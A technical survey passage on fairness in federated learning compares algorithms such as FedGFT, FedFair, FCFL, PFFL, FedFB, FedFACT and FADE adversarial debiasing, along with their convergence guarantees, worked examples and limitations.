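If every client takes one gradient step using all its data, averaging the results gives exactly one step of gradient descent on the global loss plus λG². This holds for any gap whose denominators do not depend on the model. For demographic parity, these denominators are the numbers of men and women, and for equal opportunity, the numbers of men and women with a positive label. It fails for calibration, which compares how often positive predictions are correct in each group, because the number of positive predictions changes with the model.

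Each client sends and receives one extra number per round, which is negligible next to a neural network's weights. A client can save a message by sending uₖ with its model update, but the multiplier is then based on a model that is one round old. The server needs only the sum of the contributions, so the exchange is compatible with secure aggregation.

The multiplier c becomes outdated when clients take several steps between exchanges. Suppose G starts at 0.32 and each step lowers it by 0.08. After four steps the gap is closed, but c still has its initial value, so the clients keep lowering G. After ten steps G is −0.48, a larger gap than at the start and now in favour of women. A smaller penalty weight, smaller steps or more frequent exchanges reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues saw little difference between one, two and five passes through the data per round on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal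 defendants, but this was a mild test with a simple logistic model.

A client with only one group has no local gap to penalise, but the global penalty still applies to it. For example, a client with only men has uₖ = Pₖ/M, and its gradient lowers or raises their scores depending on the sign of G.

Wang and colleagues also prove that FedGFT approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. With step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T rounds falls at a rate of log(T)/√T. The proof assumes that each client takes one stochastic gradient step per round, but clients in the experiments took many, making at least one full pass through their data.

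### Stand-ins for yes-or-no decisions

The derivation above used scores, but a lender makes yes-or-no decisions, which provide no useful gradient. Every method that trains by gradient descent therefore needs a smooth quantity in place of those decisions.

FedGFT compares groups' average scores. AgnosticFair uses Zafar's covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary. This covariance is a sum over people, so each client can compute its own part once it knows each group's overall share. Groups can have equal average scores or zero covariance and still receive positive decisions at different rates.

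FedFair compares the groups' average losses among people with the same true label. When that label is the favourable one, the difference in loss is a proxy for the equal opportunity gap, but it can be zero even when the gap is large. Suppose all the men who would repay get a score of 0.6, while half of the women who would repay get 0.9 and half get 0.4. The average logarithmic loss is 0.51 for both groups, but with a cut-off of 0.5, all of these men and only half of these women get a loan.

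FedFB uses the fact that a group's rate of positive predictions exactly equals its share of positive labels, plus its false positives, minus its false negatives, with both errors measured as shares of the group. The demographic parity gap can therefore be written in terms of error counts. FedFB replaces each count with a smooth loss, which makes the relation approximate.

### AgnosticFair: fairness when the population changes

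Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, presented AgnosticFair as the first method for fairness in federated learning. They were concerned that a model might later face a different mix of people from the one in the training data. They therefore set training up as a game in which an opponent reweights the records to make the loss as large as possible. (This opponent is unrelated to the adversary in adversarial debiasing.) The problem is

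min over w, max over α: (1/n) Σᵢ θ(xᵢ) ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

subject to | (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) θ(xᵢ) d(xᵢ) | ≤ τ

Here sᵢ is the person's group, s̄ is its average, d(xᵢ) is the distance from the decision boundary, and θ(xᵢ) is the record's weight. The weights average 1 and come from a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on chosen points. The opponent sets the curves' heights, α.

The clients and the server take turns updating w and α. With α fixed, each client minimises its reweighted loss plus λ(C − τ)², where C is the covariance across all clients. With w fixed, the loss and the covariance are both linear in α, so the server can find the best α with a linear program. This requires each curve's contribution to the loss, the total weight and the covariance. The tests used 200 curves, so each client had to send about 600 numbers, although the logistic regression had only about 40 features.

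For a linear classifier, this design also avoids a stale gap. A point's distance from the boundary is linear in the weights w, so the covariance C is too, and the server can send clients a single vector from which they can calculate C for any weights they try. This does not work for a neural network, where the distance is not linear in the weights.

Du and colleagues say that the model guarantees fairness on any client's data, but they do not prove it, and their formulation gives reason to doubt it. The fairness limit also applies when the server chooses α, so the opponent cannot expose unfair treatment by picking a weighting under which the current model violates the limit. The penalty (C − τ)² is also slightly off target, because it is smallest when the covariance C equals the tolerance τ, not when C is zero.

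### FedFair: one limit for all clients

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedFair*, replace the penalty with a constraint. Let Dᵢ be the difference between two groups' average losses at client i, among people with a chosen true label. With N clients, FedFair minimises the overall loss subject to

| (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ | ≤ ε

This is an average of the signed local gaps, not the global gap. In the lending example, such an average would be zero. Chu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Local gaps then differ only by chance, and averaging them makes the estimate more precise.

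Their fairness guarantee depends on that precision. With N clients, if σ² is the average variance of the local estimates, the true gap is below ε + r with probability at least 1 − σ²/(Nr²). For example, if σ and r are both 0.1 and there are 50 clients, the probability is at least 98%. If each client instead had to meet the limit on its own data, the corresponding bound would be 0%, and the limits might contradict each other. However, the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality as if the model were fixed before anyone saw the data. In practice, the model is trained on the same records used to compute the constraint, so the true gap may be larger than the formula implies.

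To enforce the limit, FedFair uses alternating gradient projection. The server keeps two multipliers, one for a gap that is too large in each direction. At every step, the clients send the gradients of their loss and of Dᵢ, along with the value of Dᵢ. The server takes one gradient step on the model and then updates the multipliers. For a gap in the first direction the rule is

λₐ ← max( (1 − γβ)λₐ + β(D̄ − ε), 0 )

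where D̄ is the average gap and β is the step size. With β = 0.05, an average gap of 0.3 and a limit of 0.1, the multiplier rises by about 0.01 per step. The small constant γ makes convergence easier, but it also means that the limit is not met exactly. The multiplier stops changing when D̄ − ε = γλₐ, so a positive multiplier leaves a small violation.

The method reaches a point within δ of stationary in a number of steps proportional to 1/δ⁴, so halving δ can require 16 times as many. The loss need not be convex. But every client must take part in every step, and the server updates the model after each gradient instead of after a round of local training. In their experiments, Chu and colleagues reduced the step size every 20,000 steps, which suggests that the method could require a lot of communication. Zeng and colleagues criticize AgnosticFair and a private algorithm by Rodríguez-Gálvez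 and colleagues for the same reason.

### FCFL: a limit for each client

*Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents FCFL, an algorithm that seeks fairness at each client. It gives client k a "fairness budget" εₖ, the largest local gap the client may have. Among the models that meet every budget, FCFL looks for one that minimises the loss of the worst-off client and is Pareto optimal, meaning that it cannot be improved for any client without harming another.

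Training has two stages. The first minimises the largest client loss. Since a maximum has abrupt changes of slope, FCFL replaces it with

δ ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / δ)

where lᵢ is the loss at client i. This overestimates the maximum by at most δ ln N. With 11 clients and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24, and it shrinks as the algorithm reduces δ. FCFL treats the largest budget violation in the same way. If the model meets the budgets, the next step lowers the loss. If not, the next step lowers the violation without raising the loss.

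The second stage lowers the average loss, using only steps that raise no client's loss and do not worsen the violation. The server finds the direction of each step by solving a linear program over the clients' gradients. The server therefore needs each client's gradients separately, which rules out secure aggregation in its usual form.

The starting point matters because the first stage never raises the worst client's loss. If training starts from an accurate but unfair model whose worst loss is below that of every fair model, no series of permitted steps can reach a fair model. Cui and colleagues point out that training can always start from a trivial model that satisfies the budgets, such as one that gives everybody the same answer.

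The FCFL paper proves that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-optimal model with the best worst-case loss that the budgets allow. This guarantee is hard to interpret for a neural network. The steps and the stopping rule depend only on gradients, so the algorithm may stop at a point where no small step helps but which is still far from the best fair model. FCFL also doesn't limit the global gap, since the two lenders would meet budgets of zero and still have one.

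### Bounded group loss and FedMinMax

Limiting the gap between two groups' losses can split the allowed parameter values into separate ranges, even when each loss is convex. Suppose group A's loss is w² and group B's is always 1. If the two may differ by at most 0.1, w must be near 1 or near −1, and an optimiser can get stuck in the worse range. Capping each loss at 1.1 instead leaves a single range.

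Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, therefore cap each group's average loss at ζ. This also avoids making predictions worse for one group to match another that is harder to predict. But the cap does not require equal losses, so if ζ is 0.4, group losses of 0.1 and 0.4 are both acceptable. A stricter version caps the loss separately for each true label within each group. If the loss is the error rate and the cap is 20%, the groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

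Let r(w) be the list of amounts by which the groups' losses exceed the cap. The problem becomes a search for a saddle point:

min over w, max over λ ≥ 0 with Σλₐ ≤ B: βF(w) + Σₐ λₐrₐ(w)

where F is the overall loss, β is a fixed weight and B limits the total size of the multipliers. The algorithm, PFFL, alternates between two tasks:

- With the multipliers fixed, clients run several rounds of federated averaging on the combined loss. They also send each group's share of the excess loss.
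- The server raises the multipliers of groups above the cap, using an exponential rule that shifts weight quickly towards the group with the largest accumulated excess.

PFFL returns the average of the models from all rounds. Each group's loss is a sum over clients divided by the group's total size, so a client with data from only one group can take part.

If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and its stochastic gradients are bounded, PFFL comes within ν of a saddle point. If some model also meets all the caps, the excess loss on the training data is at most (M + 2ν)/B, where M here is the largest possible loss. With M = 1 and ν = 0.05, the excess is at most 0.11 for B = 10 and 0.011 for B = 100. However, the number of rounds the proof requires grows roughly with the square of B, so the tighter guarantee takes about 100 times as many rounds.

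Hu and colleagues also bound the excess loss on new data, which FedFair's proof does not properly do. One term covers how flexible the model is, and another depends on the number of records mₐ from the group:

(M / mₐ) √( (K/2) ln(2|A| / δ) )

where K is the number of clients, |A| is the number of groups and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 50 clients, two groups, M = 1 and δ = 5%, this adds about 0.01 for a group with 1,000 records and 0.1 for a group with 100. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, which often have the most need of it.

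FedMinMax, from Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, has no cap and minimises the loss of the worst-off group directly:

min over w, max over λ ≥ 0 with Σλₐ = 1: Σₐ λₐLₐ(w)

where Lₐ is group a's average loss. It also allows clients that have only some of the groups, and Papadaki and colleagues prove that it has the same performance guarantees as minimax training on pooled data. An earlier paper on the algorithm, *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021), gives conditions under which fairness between clients and fairness between groups have the same solution. An obvious case is when each client holds all the records of one group and no others.

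FedMinMax seeks the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group. Hu and colleagues show that it is a special case of their problem with β = 0, B = 1 and a cap of zero. They object that their fairness guarantee does not apply to it, because only a model that makes perfect predictions can meet a cap of zero. But FedMinMax does not need to meet a cap, since minimizing the worst-off group's loss makes sense even when that loss cannot reach zero. The more practical drawback is that users cannot choose how much overall accuracy to give up to lower that loss.

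### FedFB: changing the weights of the examples

FedFB, from Zeng and colleagues, adds no penalty to the loss. It changes how much each group's positive and negative examples count, on two levels. At the inner level, clients train a model by federated averaging to minimise

Σₐ [ λₐL₀,ₐ + (2nₐ/n − λₐ)L₁,ₐ ]

where L₀,ₐ and L₁,ₐ are group a's losses on examples with negative and positive labels, each divided by the group's size, and nₐ/n is the group's share of the data. At the outer level, the server chooses λ to make the squared gap between groups as small as possible.

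If the model approves too few women, the server lowers λ for women. Mistakes on women who would repay then count for more, and mistakes on women who would default count for less. The server does the opposite for men, so the next model tends to approve more women and fewer men.

To update λ, the server needs only sums of group losses, which clients can send with their models through secure aggregation. FedFB exchanges these sums at most once per round, and a variant rounds each value to 10 bits to limit what it reveals. The server moves λ by a step whose size doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Unless the step size shrinks over time, the weights will keep jumping around the best values.

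Zeng and colleagues prove that, with two groups, λ converges to weights that minimise the square of the smooth version of the gap. They call this a partial guarantee. The proof takes the number of training rounds between weight updates to infinity before the number of updates, so the inner model must be fully trained before each change in the weights. The smallest gap that reweighting can achieve may also not be zero.

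### FedFACT: global and local limits together

*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows a limit on the global fairness gap and a separate limit on each client's gap. It also allows more than two groups and more than two outcomes. Each client gets its own classifier, which combines a shared model with a local one.

FedFACT criticises earlier methods for relying on smooth approximations of the model's decisions, which can leave the actual fairness gap in place and make training unstable. It instead sets the multipliers using clients' counts of their actual decisions by group and true label, a step that does not need gradients. The server updates the multipliers for the global limits, and each client updates its own for the local limits.

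The multipliers then change what each decision is worth. Without fairness limits, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If women get too few approvals, approving a woman earns a bonus. If a woman has a 45% chance of repaying and the bonus is 0.15, approving her is worth 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and rejecting her is worth 0.55, so the best decision changes from rejection to approval. The classifier does not receive the applicant's sex, so it has to average the bonus over how likely men and women are to have the applicant's features.

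Zhang, Han and colleagues turn these values into weights in a cross-entropy loss, which clients can minimise by gradient descent. They prove that the exact minimiser of this loss makes the best decisions for the given multipliers. Training therefore still uses a smooth loss, but this loss does not replace the fairness gap.

After T rounds, the result is within

ε = ρ̄ + 16B²/√T

of an equilibrium between the classifiers and the multipliers. B is the limit on the multipliers' size, and ρ̄ is the average amount by which the clients' models fell short of the best possible response. Four times as many rounds halve the second term but need not reduce ρ̄. The total falls in proportion to 1/√T only if the clients' training improves at that rate too. The proof also applies to a classifier that picks at random among the models from all rounds. In practice, Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend using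 only the last few, or just the last one.

FedFACT also has a post-processing version, whose guarantee is easier to apply to neural networks. The network is fixed, so only the multipliers are unknown, and choosing them is a convex problem. However, the result is limited by the accuracy of the network's probability estimates, and this version does need each person's group.

### From the proofs to neural networks

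AgnosticFair has no convergence theorem. For the other algorithms that train a model under a fairness penalty, limit or reweighting, these are the conditions that matter most:

| Algorithm | Requirement on the loss or training | Work between exchanges in the analysis | Clients in each exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGFT | Stationary point only; no convexity | One stochastic gradient step | Random subset trains |
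| FedFair | Stationary point only; no convexity | One gradient | All |
| FCFL | Designed for non-convex losses | One gradient | All |
| PFFL | Strongly convex loss | Several steps | All |
| FedFB | Inner training reaches its minimum | Training to convergence | All |
| FedFACT | Models stay close to the best response | Several steps | All |

The training loss is strongly convex for logistic regression with L2 regularization, but not for neural networks. Hu and colleagues tested PFFL on both logistic regression and a convolutional network, so their theorem, which assumes strong convexity, covers only some of their experiments. The ρ̄ in FedFACT's guarantee is unknown because there is normally no way to tell how far a trained network is from the best possible one.

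The results for stationary points apply to non-convex losses, but they guarantee less about fairness. At a stationary point of a penalised loss, the gradients of the accuracy and fairness terms cancel out, but the gap may still be large. Measuring the finished model is more reliable. The clients can send the same group sums as during training, and the server can check whether the model meets the limit. PFFL includes such a check and returns no model if the excess loss is too high. But this check covers only the training data. With FedFACT's limits set to one percentage point or less, the model trained on COMPAS still had a global gap of about 4 points on the test data, which Zhang, Han and colleagues attribute to the limited sample.

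Partial participation is another difficulty, particularly with phones, many of which are offline at any time. Wang and colleagues let a random subset of clients train, but their multiplier depends on the gap across all clients. Suppose only one of the two banks can take part in each round. If the server calculates the gap from that bank's applicants alone, it always gets zero. If it uses the overall numbers of men and women and doubles the bank's contribution to make up for the missing one, it gets 0.96 from bank 1 and −0.32 from bank 2. The average is the correct 0.32, but the multiplier has the wrong sign in half of the rounds. Averaging the estimates over many rounds would steady the multiplier but make it more out of date.

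## The adversary divided among clients: algorithm and theory

A federated penalty depends on the global gap, a single number computed from all clients' records. An adversary is a whole model that must learn to tell groups apart, but no client has all the records it should learn from, and some may have records from only one group. How well the adversary works therefore depends on where it runs and how the server combines the clients' versions of it.

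### Where the adversary runs

The simplest choice is to give each client its own adversary and never share it. This is local debiasing, and it has the same limits. In the first lending example, each bank approves men and women at the same rate, so bank 1's adversary can only predict "man" for everyone, and bank 2's can only predict "woman". Neither detects the global gap of 32 points. On a phone with a single owner, the adversary has no second group to compare.

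Clients can instead train copies of one adversary, which the server averages just as it averages copies of the main model. In principle, this adversary can learn from all clients' records. With both banks' data, the best estimate of the probability that an applicant is a man is 70% for approved applicants (560 of 800) and 37% for rejected applicants (440 of 1,200).

Clients can also send their records' internal representations to whoever trains the adversary. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2021) object in *Federated Adversarial Debiasing for Fair and Transferable Representations* that this adds communication and exposes more private information. Sending representations is more natural in vertical federated learning, where the parties exchange intermediate results anyway. For example, one baseline in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) is an adversary at the server that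 takes the parties' combined activations as input. The party with the protected attribute must then either share it with the server or compute the adversary's loss itself.

### What averaging does to the game

Suppose the adversary in the lending example is a logistic model that estimates the probability that an applicant is a man as σ(b + a·d). Here d is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and σ turns any number into a probability. If each bank takes one gradient step before the server averages, the result is the same as one step on the pooled data. The slope a starts at zero and rises because approved applicants are more often men.

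Now suppose each bank trains its copy to convergence. At bank 1, 90% of approved applicants and 90% of rejected applicants are men, so the best copy has a = 0 and b = ln 9, or about 2.2. At bank 2, the best copy has a = 0 and b = −2.2. The average has a = 0 and b = 0, so it gives everyone a probability of 50% and does not reflect the global gap, even though each copy is optimal for its own bank. Because its slope is zero, the average also provides no correction to the main model.

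Real training falls between these extremes. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, analyse the general case, in which one player minimises an objective and the other maximises it. In local descent-ascent, each client takes several steps for both players before the server averages. With a constant step size, this generally settles on the wrong point, even if the gradients contain no noise. They give an example with two clients, where x is the minimising player and y the maximising one:

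f₁ = x² − y² − (x − y)

f₂ = 4x² − 4y² − 32(x − y)

The joint solution for the two clients is x = y = 3.3, while client 1's own solution is 0.5 and client 2's is 4. With one local step per round, training reaches 3.3. With 50 local steps of size 0.001, Sun and Wei's formula gives 3.22, and as the number of local steps grows, the result approaches 2.25, halfway between the clients' own solutions. The two players do not interact in this example, so the error is the ordinary drift of federated averaging, affecting both players at once.

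Shrinking the step size over time removes the error, but convergence is slow. Sun and Wei's alternative is gradient tracking. At the start of a round, the clients send their gradients at the shared starting point, and the server returns the average. Each client then steps along

its current gradient − its gradient at the start + the average gradient at the start

Near the starting point the first two terms almost cancel, so each client follows the average gradient instead of its own. Sun and Wei prove that this method reaches the correct solution at a constant step size, with an error that shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The proof assumes that each client computes gradients on all of its data and that the game is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. The method also needs an extra exchange in every round.

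Another error arises when some clients take more local steps than others. *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity* (2023) shows that local descent-ascent may then converge to the solution of a different objective, one that favours the clients taking more steps. If men have faster phones than women, for instance, the result could favour the men's data.

### A round of FADE

Hong and colleagues' algorithm, FADE (Federated Adversarial Debiasing), averages the adversary. The shared model has three parts. An encoder G turns a record x into a representation z, a task head f predicts the outcome from z, and a discriminator D, which is the adversary, estimates the probability that the record belongs to group 0. Training looks for

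min over f and G, max over D: Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(f, G) + λAᵢ(G, D) ]

where Lᵢ is client i's ordinary prediction loss and λ is the weight on hiding the group. Aᵢ is the average logarithm of the probability that D gives to the correct group: log D(z) for records in group 0 and log(1 − D(z)) for records in group 1. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero the better D guesses. (The paper prints the maximum over D inside each client's term, but the algorithm trains one D for all clients.)

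A round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them f, G and D.
2. Each client draws a batch of its records and computes z = G(x).
3. If the client takes part in the adversarial game, it moves D a step in the direction that raises Aᵢ and moves G a step in the direction that lowers Lᵢ + λAᵢ. Both steps use the gradient of Aᵢ, with opposite signs, which is gradient reversal.
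4. If the client has opted out, it trains G on the prediction loss alone and leaves D unchanged.
5. In either case, the client moves f a step to lower Lᵢ, then repeats the process with new batches.
6. The server combines the returned models with its own:

θ ← β Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) θᵢ + (1 − β) θ

Here θ stands for all three parts, nᵢ is the client's number of records and N is the total for the round. Hong and colleagues call β a momentum parameter, but it holds the model back instead of carrying it further in the direction of earlier updates, as momentum usually does. With β = 0.5, their setting in the fairness experiments, the model moves only halfway to the clients' average, which is useful when a round includes few clients, since they may all belong to one group. Hong and colleagues also raise λ gradually from 0 to 1, so that the encoder learns something about the task before it has to hide the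 group. *RESFL* (2025) likewise alternates between updating the adversary and the encoder within each client's local steps.

A client may opt out to save computing power or protect its privacy, and it can reverse that choice at any time. Opting out slows the training of D for the other clients, because in Hong and colleagues' algorithm an opted-out client still returns its unchanged copy of D, which the server includes in the average. If clients with half of the round's data opt out, D moves only half as far. Those clients also don't train the encoder to hide the group in their records.

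No client sends its group label, but when a client has data from only one group, its update to D can reveal that label, because the label determines whether the update makes D more or less likely to predict "group 0". Hong and colleagues also warn that a malicious client could use the shared discriminator to steal other clients' data.

### Clients with only one group

Hong and colleagues assume that all of a client's data comes from one group, as it would on a phone with one user. This is the hardest case for an adversary, because a client with data only from men can raise its Aᵢ by making D predict "man" for every input.

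Averaging can still recover the comparison between groups. Suppose the adversary D(z) = σ(b + a·z) gives the probability that a record belongs to a man, and a and b both start at zero. One client has only men, and the other has only women, in equal numbers. In one step of size η, the men's client raises b by η/2 and a by η/2 times the men's average z. The women's client lowers b by η/2 and a by η/2 times the women's average z. When the server averages the two copies, the changes in b cancel, and the change in a is proportional to the difference between the groups' averages. An adversary trained on the pooled data would take the same first step.

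More local steps make this less reliable. As the men's client keeps training, the output of its copy of D approaches 1 for every record. The gradient that reaches the encoder is proportional to 1 − D, so it shrinks toward zero. In their experiment on the Adult census records, Hong and colleagues had each client train on only one batch per round, which largely avoids the problem. Such frequent exchanges would be a burden for phones.

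*FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in film and music recommendation, where each client holds one person's data. It applies gradient reversal only when the adversary guesses that person's attribute correctly. A wrong guess suggests that the adversary has little useful information to pass on. Skipping these cases also helps to avoid making the adversary always wrong, which for a two-valued attribute would reveal as much as always being right. Li and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on a million film ratings, with gender as the attribute. Applying reversal in every case hid gender about as well as their rule but gave the worst recommendations. Training the adversary for many rounds before starting reversal, which often stabilises training on pooled data, hid gender least well. They attribute this to the random selection of clients, which left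 the pretrained adversary unable to generalise.

### The best discriminator

Let p₁(z) and p₂(z) be the distributions of the representation in the two groups, and let α₁ and α₂ be the probabilities that each group takes part in a round. Averaged over many rounds, the discriminator maximises

α₁ E₁[log D(z)] + α₂ E₂[log(1 − D(z))]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two groups. D can take a different value at each z, so one can maximise each point separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

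α₁p₁/D = α₂p₂/(1 − D), and so D* = α₁p₁ / (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂)

This is the probability that a record with representation z comes from group 1, given how often each group takes part. To find the best encoder, substitute D* into the objective and write m for the mixture (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂)/(α₁ + α₂). The value becomes

α₁ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + α₂ KL(p₂ ‖ m) + α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ − (α₁ + α₂) log(α₁ + α₂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The encoder can change only the KL terms, so its best result is p₁ = p₂, whatever the participation rates. The minimum is then

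α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ − (α₁ + α₂) log(α₁ + α₂)

Hong and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term where there should be a minus sign. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the plus sign would give a minimum of 2 log 2, which is impossible because the logarithm of a probability cannot be positive. The minus sign gives −2 log 2, the known result for an adversary on pooled data. The error does not affect the conclusion that matched distributions are optimal, and the sign makes no difference when α₁ + α₂ = 1, because log 1 is zero.

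A more important limitation is that the derivation uses the best discriminator for the average round. If only men take part in a round, the best discriminator for that round labels every input "man" and gives the encoder no training signal. The result therefore describes training only if D changes slowly enough to reflect many rounds. It also assumes that all clients within a group have the same distribution.

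### When one group rarely takes part

Matched distributions are optimal at any participation rates, but harder to reach when the rates are unequal. If the groups take part equally often and their distributions match, D* is 0.50 everywhere. If p₁ then doubles relative to p₂ at some value of z, D* rises to 0.67 there. If the rates are 0.05 and 0.95, the same doubling moves D* only from 0.05 to about 0.095.

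The incentive to close the gap shrinks too. Suppose z is a single bit that equals 1 for two thirds of group 1 and one third of group 2. A classifier that copied this bit would have a demographic parity gap of 33 percentage points. With participation rates of 0.5 and 0.5, the objective is 0.057 above its minimum. With rates of 0.05 and 0.95, the difference is only 0.011, so the encoder gains about a fifth as much from closing the same gap. Hong and colleagues prove a general bound in their second theorem. If p₁ and p₂ differ by at most a factor of e^ε at every z, and group 1 takes part much less often, the gain from matching them is at most of the order of α₁ε/(α₁ + α₂).

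Madras and colleagues score the adversary on each group separately because of a related problem on pooled data. In their example, 95% of people are in group 0, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns that a person whose bit is 1 has about a 40% chance of being in group 1, so it predicts group 0 for everyone. Its predictions appear to show no difference between the groups, although the share of people whose bit is 1 differs by 37 percentage points.

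A federated version of separate scoring would divide each group's loss by its participation rate, which restores D* to p₁/(p₁ + p₂). But the clients would need to know the rates. They could report their groups through secure aggregation, as the penalty methods do with group counts, but FADE avoids collecting any group information. Hong and colleagues instead replace Aᵢ with

−½ Aᵢ²

The gradient of the new formula is the original gradient multiplied by the size of Aᵢ. Each client therefore gives more weight to the adversarial game when D guesses its group badly, and it can set this weight from its own loss alone. At rates of 0.05 and 0.95, a discriminator that answers 0.05 for everyone has a loss of 3.0 on the rare group and 0.05 on the common one, so the new formula gives much more weight to the rare group. If the two groups have the same distribution of z, the best constant answer rises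 from 0.05 to about 0.23. Doubling p₁ at one value of z then moves D* there to about 0.37, a change almost as large as with equal rates.

Hong and colleagues present the squared loss as a heuristic, but matched distributions remain optimal under it. The discriminator can always give the same answer regardless of z, so the encoder does best when the discriminator has no better strategy, which is the case when the distributions match. However, the squared loss cannot help with a group that never takes part, and in their Adult experiment the ordinary loss worked better when the groups were balanced.

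### User collapse

A model can become useless even when the groups' representations match perfectly. Suppose client A has only healthy men, client B has only ill men, and client C has women, half of them ill. The adversarial game reaches its optimum when the men's representations, taken together, have the same distribution as the women's. An encoder can achieve this by giving every healthy person z = 0 and every ill person z = 1, or by giving everyone z = 0.5. The discriminator can't distinguish men from women in either case, but the second encoding makes diagnosis impossible. Hong and colleagues call this second outcome user collapse, because clients with different data end up with the same representation.

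Randomly selecting clients can push training towards the bad solution. If A and C take part in a round without B, all the men in that round have z = 0 and half the women have z = 1. The discriminator learns that z = 1 indicates a woman, and the encoder then moves the representations of ill people closer to those of healthy people. The prediction loss counteracts this when clients have labels for the task. The danger is greatest when some clients have no labels or when λ is large.

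As a remedy, Hong and colleagues reward the encoder for keeping mutual information between z and the class t, measured within each client. (Their formula adds this information to a loss that the encoder minimises, which would discourage keeping it, but the text makes the intention clear.) Mutual information is hard to estimate from few records, so they use substitutes. Where clients have labels, the ordinary prediction loss already largely serves this purpose. Where they do not, one can encourage the classifier to spread its predictions over the classes. In the example above, the exact mutual information term would work only through client C, which alone has both classes. It would have no effect if every client had a single class.

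Another substitute is to give the discriminator the predicted class along with z. It then compares healthy men with healthy women and ill men with ill women, so the absence of client B no longer looks like a difference between the sexes. Hong and colleagues tested this on recognising objects in photographs from different sources. When clients had different classes, accuracy on the worst-affected task averaged 43%, and some runs failed completely. Giving the discriminator the predicted class as well raised the average to 66%.

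Hong and colleagues did not use this conditioning in their fairness experiments. They gave the discriminator only z. This setup targets demographic parity, although they measured the equalised odds gap. When base rates differ between groups, a perfect match means that the error rates sum to at least the minimum that Zhao and Gordon proved. A FADE client with labelled data could target equalised odds instead by giving the discriminator the true label, without sending that label to anyone. This would also reduce the pressure towards collapse.

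### Convergence

FADE's theorems describe the best outcome but do not show that training reaches it, and Hong and colleagues say that stable convergence is not guaranteed. The closest available convergence results are for federated minimax problems in general. Sharma, Panda and colleagues (2022) proved in *Federated Minimax Optimization* that local descent-ascent uses samples about as efficiently as any method can for several classes of non-convex problem, and that the work per client falls in proportion to the number of clients.

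Most such proofs assume a limit on how far each client's gradient may differ from the average. *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) removes this assumption by using control variates, which correct each client's steps much as gradient tracking does. The encoder's problem need not be convex, but the adversary's must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that for any fixed encoder, the adversary's gradient can be small only if the adversary is close to its best possible performance. With N clients, p local steps and T rounds, the gradient of the encoder's objective shrinks in proportion to 1/(TNp)^(1/4) if the noise has finite variance, so halving it takes 16 times as many local steps in total. With heavy-tailed noise, where gradients are occasionally extremely large, convergence is slower but still guaranteed.

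Part of this theory could apply to adversarial debiasing with single-group clients. A linear adversary with a small penalty on its weights satisfies the condition, but it detects only linear traces of the group. A neural network detects more but generally does not satisfy the condition. Zhang and Gao's algorithm also requires every client to take part in every round. *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* (2026) relaxes this requirement for a different minimax problem, training a model to rank positive cases above negative ones. Groups of clients take part in a fixed order, which biases each round's gradient, but the algorithm tracks progress over whole cycles. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, it needs about as many rounds as the best known method with full participation.

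In one special case, averaging causes no error. *Federated Affine Variational Inequalities* (Dvinskikh, Novoselov and Gasnikov, 2026) studies the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there for the real step. If the gradients are linear functions of the players' positions, apart from a constant and random noise, and every client has the same objective, then the average of the clients follows exactly the path that a central computer would take with averaged noise. This is because the average of a linear function's values equals its value at the average position. The server can therefore wait until the end of training to average. The result fails when clients have different objectives, as they do when one has data only on men and another only on women.

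*Federated Instrumental Variable Analysis via Federated Generalized Method of Moments* (2025), a paper on estimating causal effects, shows that at the end point of a game with such clients, the combined gradient must be zero for both players, though individual clients' gradients need not be. For an encoder, this means only that no small change would help it against the adversary, so the groups' representations may still be far apart.

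### An adversary at chance

A representation can still contain information about the protected attribute when the adversary does no better than guessing, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed on pooled data in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to recover the author's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network of the same design as the adversary, on its representations. The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. An attacker reached 64.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed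 only part of the information.

The likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing to counter the adversary's current weights, whereas a new attacker can train on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversarial loss and several adversaries at once, and none of these removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the main task.

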